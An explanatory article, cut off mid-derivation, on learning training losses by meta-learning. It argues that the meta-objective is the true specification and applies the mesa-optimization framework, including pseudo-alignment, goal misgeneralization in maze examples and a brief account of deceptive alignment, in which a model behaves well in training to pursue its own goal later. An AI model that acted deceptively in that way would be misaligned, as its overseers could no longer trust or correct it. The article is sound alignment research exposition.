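# The meta-objective as the true specification when a training loss is learned

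## How a training loss is learned

A loss function is the formula that a machine learning system minimises while it trains. Engineers normally write the formula by hand or choose a standard one. Loss function learning, which is part of the study of algorithms that improve other learning algorithms (meta-learning), uses an automated search instead. The search generates a loss, trains models on it, measures those models by a second criterion, called the meta-objective, and revises the loss to improve the measurements. The meta-objective is the goal that the designers actually wrote down. When the search ends, the only evidence that the resulting loss serves this goal comes from the tasks on which the search tried it.

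### What a loss does

A model is a function f_θ(x) that turns an input x into a prediction. The symbol θ stands for its adjustable numbers, a handful in a textbook exercise and billions in a language model. For each training example the data also hold the right answer y. The loss L boils the comparison between y and the prediction down to one number. When the answer is a quantity, the usual choice is the squared error, (y − f_θ(x))². Gradient descent then works out how that number would change with each entry of θ and moves all the entries a little way downhill:

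θ_new = θ − α ∇_θ L(y, f_θ(x))

Here ∇_θ L is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and α is the learning rate, which sets the step length. Training repeats the step many thousands of times. People's intentions affect these updates only through the data and L. For this reason, Raymond (2024), in *Meta-Learning Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks*, blames a misaligned loss on the people who specified it, not on the system that minimised it.

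Even a hand-written loss is usually a compromise. In classification, people care about the error rate, the share of wrong answers. But a tiny change in θ seldom flips an answer, so the error rate is flat almost everywhere and gives gradient descent no slope to follow. Engineers therefore train on cross-entropy, a smooth penalty that grows as the model puts less probability on the right answer. In a small example from Raymond, the error rate and the cross-entropy are lowest at different values of the model's parameter. A loss has to both represent the goal and make training go well, and these demands can conflict. A search may therefore find a formula that produces better models than a hand-written loss does, even if nobody would write that formula down as a statement of the goal.

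### Fitting a signal and selecting one

Chat assistants owe part of their training to a learned signal of another sort, the reward model. Human raters compare two answers to the same prompt, and a network r_φ, with adjustable numbers φ, learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, set out the standard recipe. It assumes that raters prefer answer y_w to answer y_l, given prompt x, with probability

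exp r_φ(y_w, x) / (exp r_φ(y_w, x) + exp r_φ(y_l, x))

and it picks the φ that makes the recorded choices most probable. Only afterwards does a language model train against the scores. By this standard a reward model is good if it predicts what raters choose, and nobody has to train anything on it to find that out.

A loss can also be selected by its results. Researchers train a model on a candidate signal, measure the model's performance, and keep or adjust the signal accordingly. Lu and colleagues write the aim as maximising the expected value of η(π_K), where π_K is the model after K training steps on the candidate loss and η is some measure of its downstream performance. The choice does not depend on whether the loss looks like a sensible statement of the goal. Here, a learned loss means any training signal that a search selected in this way, whether it is a loss function, a reward function,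 or a rule that sets targets for a model's outputs.

### The two loops

The plainest version of the procedure is ML³, which Bechtle, Grefenstette and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Learning via Learned Loss*, introduced. Their learned loss M_φ is itself a small neural network, with two hidden layers of 40 units in the basic experiments. It takes the right answer y and the prediction f_θ(x) and puts out a single number. There are thus two sets of adjustable numbers, θ in the model and φ in the loss, and the algorithm alternates between them:

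1. Set the model's θ to random values and draw examples (x, y) from a task.
2. Take one ordinary training step on the current learned loss: θ_new = θ − α ∇_θ M_φ(y, f_θ(x)).
3. Compute a hand-written task loss on the updated model. For regression this is the squared error, L_T = (y − f_θ_new(x))².
4. Change the learned loss so that the task loss would have come out lower: φ ← φ − η ∇_φ L_T, where η is now the outer step size.
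5. Go back to step 1 with the new φ.

The inner loop takes a training step on M_φ, and the outer loop revises φ. The task loss is the meta-objective.

In step 4, L_T depends on φ only through θ_new, because φ does not appear in the formula for L_T itself. A different training loss would have produced different weights. The chain rule makes this dependence explicit.

∇_φ L_T = (∇_f L_T) · (∇_θ_new f_θ_new) · (∇_φ θ_new), with ∇_φ θ_new = −α ∇_φ ∇_θ M_φ(y, f_θ(x))

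The factors measure, from left to right, how the task loss changes with the prediction, how the prediction changes with the weights, and how the weights after the step change with the loss that produced them. The last factor is a derivative of a derivative, which makes the method compute-intensive when the inner loop is long.

In a toy example with one model parameter and one loss parameter, the model's prediction is θ, the right answer is 3, and the learned loss is φ(3 − θ)², so the search can adjust only the multiplier φ. With θ starting at 0 and an inner step size of α = 0.1, one inner step gives θ_new = 0.6φ, where the task loss is (3 − 0.6φ)². At φ = 1 the task loss is 5.76 and its gradient in φ is −2.88, so the outer step raises φ. The search settles at φ = 5, where a single inner step brings the prediction to exactly 3.

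The inner loop can also run for several steps before the outer loop scores the result, though Bechtle and colleagues found that updating φ after every inner step worked better. Raymond points out that scoring after a few steps favours losses that train models fast, while scoring at the end of a full run favours losses that train them well. Raymond adds that most work uses partial runs to save computation.

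The outer loop can also run without gradients. In *Evolved Policy Gradients*, Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2018) worked on reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts in an environment and collects rewards. Their meta-objective was the agent's final return, its total reward per episode after a whole training run. This can't be written as an explicit function of φ, so they used evolution strategies. The outer loop adds random noise to φ to make many slightly different losses, trains a new agent on each, and moves φ towards the noise that led to higher returns. Raymond, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Fast and Efficient Local Search for Genetic Programming Based Loss Function Learning*, used an evolutionary search to build formulas from operations such as addition, square roots and logarithms. They then tuned the coefficients with the ML³ gradient, summing the task losses when there were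 several tasks. A language model can also write candidate losses as code. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that such searches typically evaluate tens of candidates, while a blind search over formulas may need thousands.

All these methods solve, more or less exactly, the nested problem that Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks*, give as the general form. With the learned loss written in, it reads:

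choose φ to minimise Σ_i L_meta(θ_i(φ); validation data of task i),
where θ_i(φ) is the θ that minimises M_φ(θ; training data of task i)

The validation data are examples held back from the inner loop. The ML³ pseudocode omits this precaution and scores the updated model on the same examples used to update it. Hospedales and colleagues point out that the two levels are asymmetric: the inner loop minimises whatever loss the outer loop sets and cannot change it.

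After the search, φ stays fixed and the outer loop no longer runs. A new model starts from random weights and trains on M_φ alone, without the task loss. Bechtle and colleagues present this as an advantage because the learned loss can be used where the task loss would be unavailable or slow, and they report faster training on new tasks. But the updates also no longer depend on the meta-objective. Engineers may still compute it to test the finished model, but if the learned loss diverges from it during training, nothing in the procedure corrects the divergence.

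One of the ML³ experiments shows how different the learned loss and the meta-objective can be. The model was sin(ωx) with one unknown, the frequency ω, and the data came from a sine wave of frequency ν. Squared error has many local minima in this problem, and gradient descent gets stuck in them. For meta-training the researchers therefore used (ω − ν)² as the task loss, which requires the true frequency and so would not be available when fitting real data. The learned loss took only y and the prediction as inputs, yet it formed a smooth bowl around the right frequency. Houthooft and colleagues went further by leaving the reward out of the learned loss's inputs in most of their environments, so a new agent can learn to collect reward without using any reward values in its updates. In both cases the learned loss has to reproduce the guidance of the meta-objective from inputs that were correlated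 with it during meta-training.

### What kinds of signal researchers have learned

Researchers began searching for supervised losses early, and these remain the best-studied case. Raymond surveys learned replacements for cross-entropy in image classification, along with losses for object detection and for training on mislabelled data. Researchers also search for reward functions. Bai, Cheng and Jin (2023), in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, review work that runs an evolutionary outer loop around ordinary reinforcement learning, including searches for shaping rewards, which are extra rewards that help an agent learn when the original reward is rare.

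A reinforcement learning system can also learn the targets of its updates without an explicit loss formula. The leading example is Google DeepMind's DiscoRL, which *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) describes and *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) summarises. A "teacher" network takes in the agent's actions, rewards and predictions and outputs the action probabilities and predictions that the agent should have produced. The agent's weights are then updated to bring its outputs closer to those targets. The outer loop differentiates through these updates and adjusts the teacher so that agents earn more reward. Afterwards, the teacher's weights stay frozen while new agents learn from it. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) applies a similar scheme to repeated two-player games, also with a frozen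 rule at deployment. Goldie and colleagues also cover the related topic of learned optimizers, which turn gradients into weight changes but leave the human-written loss unchanged.

Most recently, researchers have learned losses for training language models after pretraining. Lu and colleagues had GPT-4 write candidate losses for training on human preference data. For each valid candidate, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model, scored it on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions on which GPT-4 grades the answers, and returned the score to GPT-4 before its next proposal. After about 100 candidates, they singled out a loss they named DiscoPOP, a blend, in varying proportions, of a logistic and an exponential penalty. The inner loop still trains on human judgements, but the search ranks candidate losses by GPT-4's grades. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) reports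 a two-stage variant that searches for the loss on simulated robot-control tasks and then applies it to language models. In *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents rewrite the reinforcement learning algorithm for a small mathematics model, including its loss, and evaluated 64 versions.

### Tasks, meta-training conditions and shift

Hospedales and colleagues say that a task can be loosely defined as a dataset and a loss. In reinforcement learning, it is an environment and its reward. In theory, tasks are drawn from a probability distribution, and the search minimises the average meta-objective over that distribution. A real search uses a finite list of tasks, sometimes only one. For example, ML³ meta-trained on a single, randomly drawn sine curve in its basic regression experiment.

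The meta-training distribution covers the tasks, types of model and lengths of training on which the outer loop scores the learned loss. A search holds all three constant, but they can differ between searches, as they did when Gaspard repeated the DiscoRL procedure on a small budget. Both searches rewarded the teacher for raising the agents' reward. DeepMind's released rule came from 103 games that people had designed, and the agents were convolutional networks that learned from images over 20 to 200 million steps. Gaspard's rule came from sixteen games that random neural networks defined, and the agents were small networks that learned from short lists of numbers over 100,000 to 1 million steps.

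The meta-objective is the criterion used to assign those scores. Hospedales and colleagues mention validation performance, learning speed and robustness as options, and people choose among them just as they choose a hand-written loss. Xia and colleagues used a weighted average over six mathematics benchmarks. To favour the harder tests, they gave a weight of 0.2 to each of the two sets of problems from the AIME, an American competition, and 0.15 to each of the other four. Different weights could have ranked a different algorithm first.

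Distribution shift is any difference between the conditions of meta-training and those in which someone later uses the learned loss. Hospedales and colleagues use "domain shift" for the narrower case in which only the inputs change and the objective stays the same. For a learned loss, using a larger model or a longer run is also a distribution shift. So is changing the learning rate in the toy example, where the search arrived at φ = 5 with a learning rate of 0.1. At 0.3, the first step from θ = 0 overshoots the answer of 3 and lands on 9, and every further step doubles the error, although the task is the same. Hospedales and colleagues call it meta-overfitting when what a search learned on its source tasks does not carry over to the target tasks, and they describe this as relatively common when there are few source tasks.

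### From what designers want to the trained model

Learning a training loss involves four things: what the designers want, the meta-objective, the learned loss, and the trained model. Lu and colleagues wanted language models that match human preferences. Their meta-objective was the MT-Bench grade, their learned loss was the DiscoPOP formula, and their trained model was the one fine-tuned with that formula. Each of the last three is a proxy for the one before it and can be a poor one.

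The *specification gap* lies between what the designers want and the meta-objective. For example, GPT-4's grades on a fixed set of questions are not the same as the preferences of the people who will use the model. The *search gap* lies between the meta-objective and the learned loss. It arises because the search may stop before finding the best loss even for its own tasks, and because it has no scores from conditions outside the meta-training distribution. The *training gap* lies between the learned loss and the trained model. A model can reach a low loss on its training data and still act on other inputs as if it had learned a different goal. For models that are themselves optimizers, the alignment literature treats this as a difference between the base objective, which training used to select the model, and the mesa-objective, which the model pursues. When designers write the training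 loss by hand, that loss is their specification, so there is no search gap.

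## In what sense the meta-objective is the specification

When a search selects one objective because it produces good results on another, the two can later diverge. Alignment researchers first worked out this problem for trained models in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, which examines the gap between a training loss and the model that training produces. Much, but not all, of its reasoning also applies to the gap between a meta-objective and a learned loss.

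### Base objectives and mesa-objectives

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective that the system explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching for a good shape. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through possible settings of a model's parameters. They call it the base optimizer, and the criterion by which it selects among models is the base objective. An image classifier trained this way usually does no search of its own. But a model could learn to plan if planning helps with the task, and then the model is a second optimizer, called a mesa-optimizer. The criterion by which it chooses among its plans is the mesa-objective.

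Programmers specify only the base objective. The mesa-objective is whatever objective happened to give good results in training, so the two may agree on all past training data and disagree elsewhere, a condition Hubinger and colleagues call pseudo-alignment. In their example, an agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. The base objective gives 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. In these mazes, an objective that gives 1 for reaching something red produces the same scores. In new mazes with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may reliably go to the doors, reliably go to the red objects, or fail to get anywhere.

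The example was hypothetical, but a similar experiment soon followed. As the alignment researcher Jan Leike recounts in *What is inner alignment?*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on maze games that rewarded it for reaching a yellow gem. When they then made it choose between a yellow star and a red gem, it consistently chose the star.

Hubinger and colleagues define outer alignment as the problem of closing the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intend, and inner alignment as the problem of closing the gap between the mesa-objective and the base objective. This division assumes that the programmers specified the base objective. The paper also mentions meta-optimization, in which a further optimizer produces or tunes the base optimizer. It places meta-optimization one layer above the base optimizer and mesa-optimization one layer below. Learned losses belong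 to the upper layer, which the paper sets aside as a different topic.

### The argument one layer up

The case for treating the meta-objective as the specification of a learned loss runs as follows.

1. Designers write the meta-objective. They do not write the learned loss.
2. The outer loop scores each candidate loss by the models it trains on the meta-training tasks, and keeps a candidate that scores well, whatever the reason for the score.
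3. Two candidates that train equally good models on those tasks get the same score, even if they would train very different models elsewhere.
4. After the search, engineers freeze the chosen loss, and new models update on it alone.
5. Hence the evidence that training serves the meta-objective covers only the conditions in which the outer loop measured it.

The maze example carries over with a little algebra. Suppose that the learned loss for a maze agent depends on the place where the agent ends its run. Let d be 1 if that place is a door and 0 if not, and let c be 1 if it is red and 0 if not. The loss is

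M = −(a·d + b·c)

and the outer loop adjusts a and b. The meta-objective counts the doors that the trained agents reach. In meta-training all doors are red and nothing else is, so d always equals c and the loss reduces to −(a + b)·d. The scores show the search that a + b should be positive. They contain no information about how to divide the sum between a and b. Suppose the search stops at a = 0.2 and b = 0.8. In a maze with a blue door and a red key, ending at the door then gives a loss of −0.2 and ending at the key gives −0.8. An agent that learns well from this loss goes to the key.

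Further training has a different effect here than in the original example. There, the agent acquired its pseudo-aligned mesa-objective in the old mazes. If its programmers keep training it on the base objective in the new mazes, it gets no reward for reaching red objects, and the updates push it towards doors. An agent trained on a pseudo-aligned loss may start from random weights and never have been in an old maze. It learns to fetch the key in the new maze, and further training only makes it better at this.

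Steps 1 and 4 of the argument are weaker in some settings than in others. Besides writing the meta-objective, designers choose the inputs of the loss and the family of formulas that the search may explore. In the previous section's toy example, the loss was φ(3 − θ)². Any positive φ puts the lowest loss at the right answer, so the search could have moved the target only by choosing a negative φ. The maze loss would have been equally safe if its designers had left colour out of its inputs. Step 1 is therefore strongest for flexible losses, such as the small neural networks of ML³, and weakest for a search over a few coefficients in a formula that people already trust. Step 4 assumes a frozen loss. An outer loop that kept running under the new conditions would register the missing doors and could correct b.

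### A standard and a training signal

The meta-objective is the specification in the sense that it is the standard by which people judge the learned loss. If "specification" instead means the signal that shapes the model, then the learned loss is the specification, because the model's updates depend on no other goal that anyone chose.

Research on reward design made this distinction long before the current work on learned losses. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues describe a designer who has one reward function for evaluating an agent's behaviour and must choose another to build into the agent to guide it. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), a theoretical paper on when rewards can express a goal, also gives separate treatment to the case where a designer holds the preferences and another agent learns, and where the designer may observe more than the agent does.

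Such differences in information are one reason to make the two functions differ. *Optimization Encoders* (2026), which concerns networks that represent signals such as images, gives the general rule for two-loop training. The inner objective must be computable from what is observable at test time, but the outer objective may use supervision that exists only in meta-training. Another reason is the learner's limits. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, start from the finding that a designer whose agent has limited abilities can do better by giving it goals that differ from the designer's own. For example, an agent that plans only a few moves ahead may need a reward for progress toward a destination, even if the designer cares only about reaching it.

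A learned loss is not flawed just because its formula looks unlike the meta-objective. The two score different things. A meta-objective scores finished models, and through them the losses they were trained on, while a learned loss scores single outputs or runs during training. A loss agrees with its meta-objective if, under stated conditions, models trained on the loss do well on the meta-objective. This can be true for one learner and not for another. For example, if a reward for progress helps a short-sighted agent reach its goal, an agent that plans further ahead may find a way to keep collecting the reward without ever reaching the goal.

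Alex Turner's essay *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* criticizes a common alignment strategy. As the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI, 2023) summarizes it, the strategy is to capture what people want very closely in a loss function, train an AI on it, and get the AI to care only about that objective. Turner argues that every step contains either a serious and unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption. His objection does not apply to the claim that the meta-objective is a standard for the loss, but it is a reason not to require the learned loss to copy that standard faithfully. Work on learned losses already proceeds without this requirement.

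Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, notes that a search free to choose any loss could settle on a vacuous one, such as a reward function that gives every output the maximum. Researchers usually prevent this by tying the outer criterion to an objective measure of task performance. Gershman is interested in agents that generate their goals from their internal state, and he notes that the usual learned losses are not examples of this. The need for such a measure is a reason to call the meta-objective the specification, because without it there would be no fact about whether a learned loss is a good one.

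### The specification that the search tested

An outer loop cannot compute a bare meta-objective such as "maximise the agent's reward" without tasks to compute it on and a procedure that turns a loss into a trained model. The search therefore minimises a sum over the meta-training tasks, computed on models trained with a particular architecture, learning rate and number of steps. If any of these change, the sum is a different function of φ, though people would still call the meta-objective by the same name. For example, the two DiscoRL searches had meta-objectives with the same name but computed them on different games and different agents.

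*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) makes a related point about rewards that people write by hand. A designer thinks of some training scenarios and makes sure that the reward leads to the right behaviour in them. In new scenarios, such as unfamiliar types of terrain, an agent that optimises the same reward may do things the designer never wanted. The paper therefore treats a reward function as an observation about what its designer wants, to be interpreted in the context it was designed for. Its method infers the true objective from the written reward and the training environment, and then plans cautiously in new environments.

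A learned loss seems to call for more caution than a hand-written one. Someone who writes "1 for reaching a door" has an idea of a door that includes blue ones, so the formula is evidence about cases the writer never considered. The learned values a = 0.2 and b = 0.8 are no evidence of whether the designers care about doors or red things. Any such evidence is in the meta-objective, because people wrote it and because it often still gives an answer outside the meta-training tasks. In a maze with blue doors, for example, we can easily count the doors an agent reaches, and the count shows that the loss has gone wrong there. This seems the best reason to treat the meta-objective, rather than the learned loss, as the statement of what the designers wanted, even though training does not use the meta-objective.

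### How far a learned loss resembles a mesa-objective

Read literally, the 2019 definition makes an inner loop with a learned loss an optimizer. The loop searches for settings of θ that give low values of a function it explicitly represents, and another search selected that function for its results. The learned loss relates to the meta-objective as a mesa-objective does to a base objective, in that both the learned loss and the mesa-objective are selected by results on a limited set of tasks. This is the similarity that matters most for the argument.

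The two cases differ in other ways. It is an open question whether a model produced by ordinary training optimises anything. Hubinger and colleagues devoted much of their 2019 paper to the conditions under which a model would, and stressed that these conditions were poorly understood. The question doesn't arise with a learned loss, because engineers built the optimiser themselves and left only its objective to be learned.

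A learned loss can also be inspected, because it is a separate function that anyone with the file can evaluate on any input. A mesa-objective, if a model has one, is instead somewhere in the model's weights, and Leike warns that even a learned representation of the reward may be hard to access. For the sine-wave experiment, Bechtle and colleagues plotted their learned loss against the frequency ω and marked the true value with a red line, so readers can see that the loss is lowest near the true value.

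Such plots have limits. The sine model had a single parameter, so one curve showed everything, but a loss with dozens of inputs can only be plotted in slices. Updates use only the gradient, so the height of the curve means little, and adding 1,000 to the loss everywhere would change nothing. A plot also reveals a fault only if someone thinks to include the relevant inputs. The maze designers would find the fault if they evaluated their loss at a red key, but if they had thought of red keys, they would probably have put some in the meta-training mazes. Rules like DiscoRL compute targets partly from the agent's current predictions, so the targets move as the agent learns, and there may be no fixed surface to plot.

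A learned loss also need not be a planner. Hubinger and colleagues' most worrying scenario is deceptive alignment, in which a capable model with the wrong objective behaves well during training because it models the training process and expects to pursue its own objective later. The learned loss in the basic ML³ experiments is a small network that maps a few numbers to one. It does not choose actions or represent the search that produced it, so it cannot be deceptive in this sense. It can still be pseudo-aligned, because that requires only that two functions agree on a limited set of cases. Models trained on a learned loss may become mesa-optimizers like any others, and their objectives may then differ from a loss that already differs from the meta-objective.

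### Whether the loss still receives the reward

Learned losses differ in how much information they receive about the task's goal. The supervised version of ML³ receives the correct answer and DiscoRL's teacher network receives the rewards, while the losses of *Evolved Policy Gradients* mostly did not use the reward. For ML³'s reinforcement learning version, Bechtle and colleagues list the inputs as the states, the actions, the probabilities the agent gave those actions, and task information such as the goal's position. They do not list the reward, although their pseudocode for meta-training passes it to the update step.

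If the loss receives the reward as an input, changing the reward can change what the model is trained to do. For example, if engineers start rewarding keys instead of doors, a loss that learned to raise reward will train agents to fetch keys. The search has mostly found a way of learning from rewards, which is likely to break under new conditions. If the loss does not receive the reward, its parameters φ have to substitute for it. They encode which observable features went together with reward in meta-training, and the loss keeps training agents toward those features even if that relation changes. Task information such as a goal position is an intermediate case that lets the target move within one kind of task but does not allow for a new kind of goal.

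With the true reward as an input, the right loss is available to the search, but whether the search selects it still depends on the tasks. If the true reward r replaces the door indicator d in the maze loss, then M = −(w·r + b·c). In mazes where all doors and nothing else are red, r equals c at every place where a run can end, so the tasks again constrain only the sum, w + b, and the search may put most of the weight on colour. Only tasks in which colour and reward differ can separate w from b.

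Leike defines inner alignment using a closely related case from meta-reinforcement learning, in which a network, the outer policy, faces a series of new problems and learns how to learn within each. In Leike's variant, the network receives no rewards while it works on a problem. Its trainers compute the rewards afterwards and use the sum to update it. To do well, the network has to learn which features of its observations correlate with reward, so it ends up with an implicit reward function. Leike calls the network inner misaligned if this function does not match the desired one on a problem at test time.

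His simplest example is a bandit, a row of levers with unknown payoffs. Pulling a lever returns a list of numbers o but no reward, and the trainers compute the reward as f(o), where f is fixed. At test time f stays the same, but the observations come from a different distribution, where the network's approximation of f may be poor. For instance, let o be a single number and f(o) = o². If all observations in training lie between 0 and 1, the rule "prefer the larger number" ranks the levers exactly as f does. Suppose that at test time one lever returns −0.9 and another returns 0.5. Their rewards are 0.81 and 0.25, but a network that learned the rule will try both and then keep pulling the worse one.

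In Leike's case, the network that has learned a stand-in for f is also the one that acts. With a reward-free learned loss, the stand-in is in the loss, and a separate agent learns from it. This makes the stand-in easier to examine, but every agent trained on the loss inherits the same error. Leike adds that an agent can cause distribution shift itself, because its behaviour changes which situations it encounters. For example, a game-playing model that uses toxic language drives away some of its users, and those who remain prefer other games. A learned loss may similarly cause its own distribution shift if it trains agents well enough to reach states that no agent reached in meta-training. Leike thinks retraining on a trusted reward can deal with much of the problem, but this requires such a reward to be available under the new conditions.

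### Learning failure and goal failure

A learned loss can fail under new conditions even if its minimum is still at the right answer. This happened with the toy loss when a higher learning rate made training diverge. It is a learning failure, meaning that the loss trains a model that does nothing well. The maze loss with too much weight on colour produces a goal failure, meaning that the trained agent is competent but pursues something the meta-objective does not reward.

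*Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (Hubinger, 2020) draws the same distinction for trained models. A model's behavioural objective is, roughly, the goal that an ideal observer would infer from what the model does. The model is capability robust if it still pursues that goal well under new conditions, and objective robust if the goal itself fits the base objective. When the meta-objective takes the place of the base objective, a learning failure corresponds to a loss of capability robustness, and a goal failure corresponds to a loss of objective robustness.

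"Competent" is hard to define. In the comments on Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022), a post that sorts failures in a similar way, one reader noted that it cannot mean earning high reward or doing what people want, since a competent agent with the wrong goal does neither. Another pointed out that every policy, however senseless, is optimal for some reward function, and suggested counting behaviour as competent if it scores high on a reward function that people would find reasonable. When the loss is learned, engineers can also measure how far the agent has reduced it, since the loss is a candidate for the goal the agent is pursuing. This check is not sufficient, because a flexible loss may be low for nonsensical outputs that no model produced during the search.

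Engineers cannot distinguish the failures by the meta-objective alone, because an agent that spins on the spot and an agent that fetches the key every time both reach zero doors. They also have to look at what the agents do, since the failures call for different responses. Engineers will notice a model that does nothing well and discard it or adjust the learning rate. But if nobody computes the meta-objective, they may mistake a model that does the wrong thing well for a success. More training or a better learner makes such a model worse.

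### Outer or inner

Whether a loss that fails outside its meta-training tasks is an outer or an inner alignment problem depends on definitions the field has never settled. Hubinger and colleagues defined inner alignment for models that are themselves optimizers. Many people now use the term for any case in which a model learned the wrong thing from a correct objective. For example, *Week 3: Inner Alignment*, from an AI safety course at MIT, includes shortcuts and contextual cues that correlate with reward in training but not later.

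Wentworth (2020), in *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, argued for the opposite assignment. He defines outer alignment as requiring that, for every possible system, good performance in the training environment be a good proxy for good performance in deployment. If even one system does well in training but badly in deployment, the objective together with its environment was a poor proxy, and the failure is outer. Inner alignment problems then arise only when the optimizer fails to find the best system by its own criterion. In the comments, Ngo objected that no training environment matches deployment, so in practice every problem would be an outer one. Wentworth later added that his critics defined the terms differently, counting generalisation error as an inner alignment failure. He called this a reasonable distinction but found the names misleading.

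Hubinger's 2020 definition excludes distribution shift from outer alignment by assuming perfect training and infinite data. An objective is outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it under those conditions aims at things that people would approve of. Another participant in the discussion of Wentworth's post showed why the assumption of infinite data matters, using an example in which a reward function gives +100 for walking into lava but the training world has no lava. If outer alignment concerned only the training world, this reward function would count as outer aligned, and an agent that later walks into lava because of it would be acceptable too.

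A learned loss may fail to be outer aligned even when its meta-objective is outer aligned. The maze loss is not outer aligned by Hubinger's definition, because the agents that do best on it with unlimited data, including data with red keys, go to the keys. The meta-objective, which counts doors, may still be perfectly outer aligned. People have to ask about outer alignment only once for a hand-written loss, but for a learned loss they have to ask about both the meta-objective and the loss, because one can be outer aligned without the other.

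In Wentworth's usage, the fault lies in the designers' choice of mazes. They tested "doors reached where all doors are red", which is a poor proxy for doors reached in general. The search did nothing wrong, since no other loss would have scored higher. In his terms, the search would be at fault if the outer loop had overlooked a better loss for the same mazes. The distinction is useful because these two parts of the search gap need different remedies. More varied tasks help when the proxy is poor, and a longer or better search helps when a better loss was overlooked.

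Ngo's 2022 post classifies competent but undesirable behaviour in a new environment as an outer failure if the original reward function gives it high reward, and as an inner failure if the reward is low. If the meta-objective counts as the original reward function, fetching the key is an inner failure, because the agent reaches no doors. If the learned loss counts, the failure is outer, because the loss favours what the agent does. Ngo also offers a causal version, based on whether the main cause was incorrect training rewards or the tendencies of the learning process. Here too the answer depends on the loop. The signal was wrong in the agent's own training run, but every score in the outer loop was correct, and something else, perhaps the starting values of a and b, led to the preference for colour. "Outer" and "inner" are therefore ambiguous for a learned loss unless the writer specifies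 the loop. It is clearer to name the two objectives that disagree and the conditions under which they do.

Ngo also warns that if the new environment is very different from the old one, there may be several reasonable ways to extend the original reward function to it, which makes a bad specification harder to distinguish from a bad generalisation. Counting doors is straightforward in a maze with blue doors, but less so in a building with hatches, gates and curtains. The same problem applies to the meta-objective. It is greater when the meta-objective is something like GPT-4's grades on a set of questions, and someone uses the learned loss to train models on work that GPT-4 cannot judge. The designers then can no longer use the grades to check whether the loss has departed from what they specified, and would have to decide what they meant.

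## What meta-training guarantees mathematically

Agents trained with the maze loss scored perfectly in every red-door maze, but then went to a red key. How much designers can infer from a good meta-training score depends on how far the new conditions differ from those of the search. A short argument from probability theory gives exact limits on this inference. Most of the results come from the theory of supervised learning, with whole tasks replacing single examples.

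### What the search measures

Let t stand for a task together with the other conditions under which the outer loop scores a loss, such as the type of model, the learning rate and the length of training. S(φ, t) is the expected score on the meta-objective of a new model that trains on t with the learned loss φ, averaged over random starting weights and other chance events. Scores run from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect), so a meta-objective without natural limits, such as points in a video game, first needs a floor and a cap. If meta-training tasks come from the probability distribution p, the quality of the loss on p is

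J_p(φ) = Σ_t p(t) · S(φ, t)

Deployment tasks come from some other distribution q. The designers need a high J_q(φ), which is the same sum with q(t) in place of p(t), but the search has information only about J_p.

If two losses train equally good models on every task that p can produce, they have the same J_p, even if their models perform differently on other tasks. In the maze example, a loss weighted towards doors and a loss weighted towards colour both have a J_p of 1, although in mazes with a blue door and a red key one scores 1 and the other 0. Adding more red-door mazes or improving the search algorithm would not help distinguish them. Exact ties are probably rare in practice, but noise in the scores can easily hide a small difference.

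Reward learning has a similar problem, because the data often fit several reward functions equally well. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) cites earlier work that reduced this ambiguity by combining behavioural data from several tasks. More varied tasks help with learned losses for the same reason.

### A different mix of the same tasks

The total variation distance TV(p, q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to any one set of tasks. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no task in common. Some tasks are more common under q than under p, and their extra weight adds up to TV(p, q). The remaining tasks lose the same amount, because the probabilities in each distribution sum to 1. The change in quality is

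J_q(φ) − J_p(φ) = Σ_t (q(t) − p(t)) · S(φ, t)

Since every score lies between 0 and 1, the tasks that gained weight add between 0 and TV(p, q) to this sum. The tasks that lost weight subtract between 0 and TV(p, q). The total therefore cannot exceed TV(p, q) in either direction:

|J_q(φ) − J_p(φ)| ≤ TV(p, q)

*Generalization of Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Fallah, Mokhtari and Ozdaglar, 2021) uses the general form of this fact, which is that the total variation between two distributions is the largest gap between their averages for any quantity that ranges from 0 to 1.

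Designers also want to know how much better a different loss would have done. Let φ_p be the best loss on p and φ_q the best on q. Then

J_q(φ_p) ≥ J_p(φ_p) − TV(p, q) ≥ J_p(φ_q) − TV(p, q) ≥ J_q(φ_q) − 2·TV(p, q)

The middle step holds because no loss beats φ_p on p, and the outer two apply the bound above. A loss that is optimal in meta-training is therefore at most 2·TV(p, q) short of the best loss for deployment. If the search stopped ε short of the optimum on p, the gap is at most ε + 2·TV(p, q). Fallah and colleagues prove a result of this form for a method that learns a model's starting weights. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) shows the same factor of two for a classifier trained on one distribution and used on another.

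The factor of two is sometimes needed. Suppose half of the meta-training tasks are type A and half are type B. One loss trains perfect models on A and useless ones on B, and another does the reverse. Both score 0.5, and the search keeps the one that works on A. If deployment has 40% A and 60% B, the total variation distance is only 0.1, but the chosen loss scores 0.4 where the other would have scored 0.6, a gap of twice the distance.

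A different bound is often tighter when the loss did very well in meta-training. Call 1 − S(φ, t) the shortfall on task t, and suppose that q gives no task more than c times its weight under p. Then

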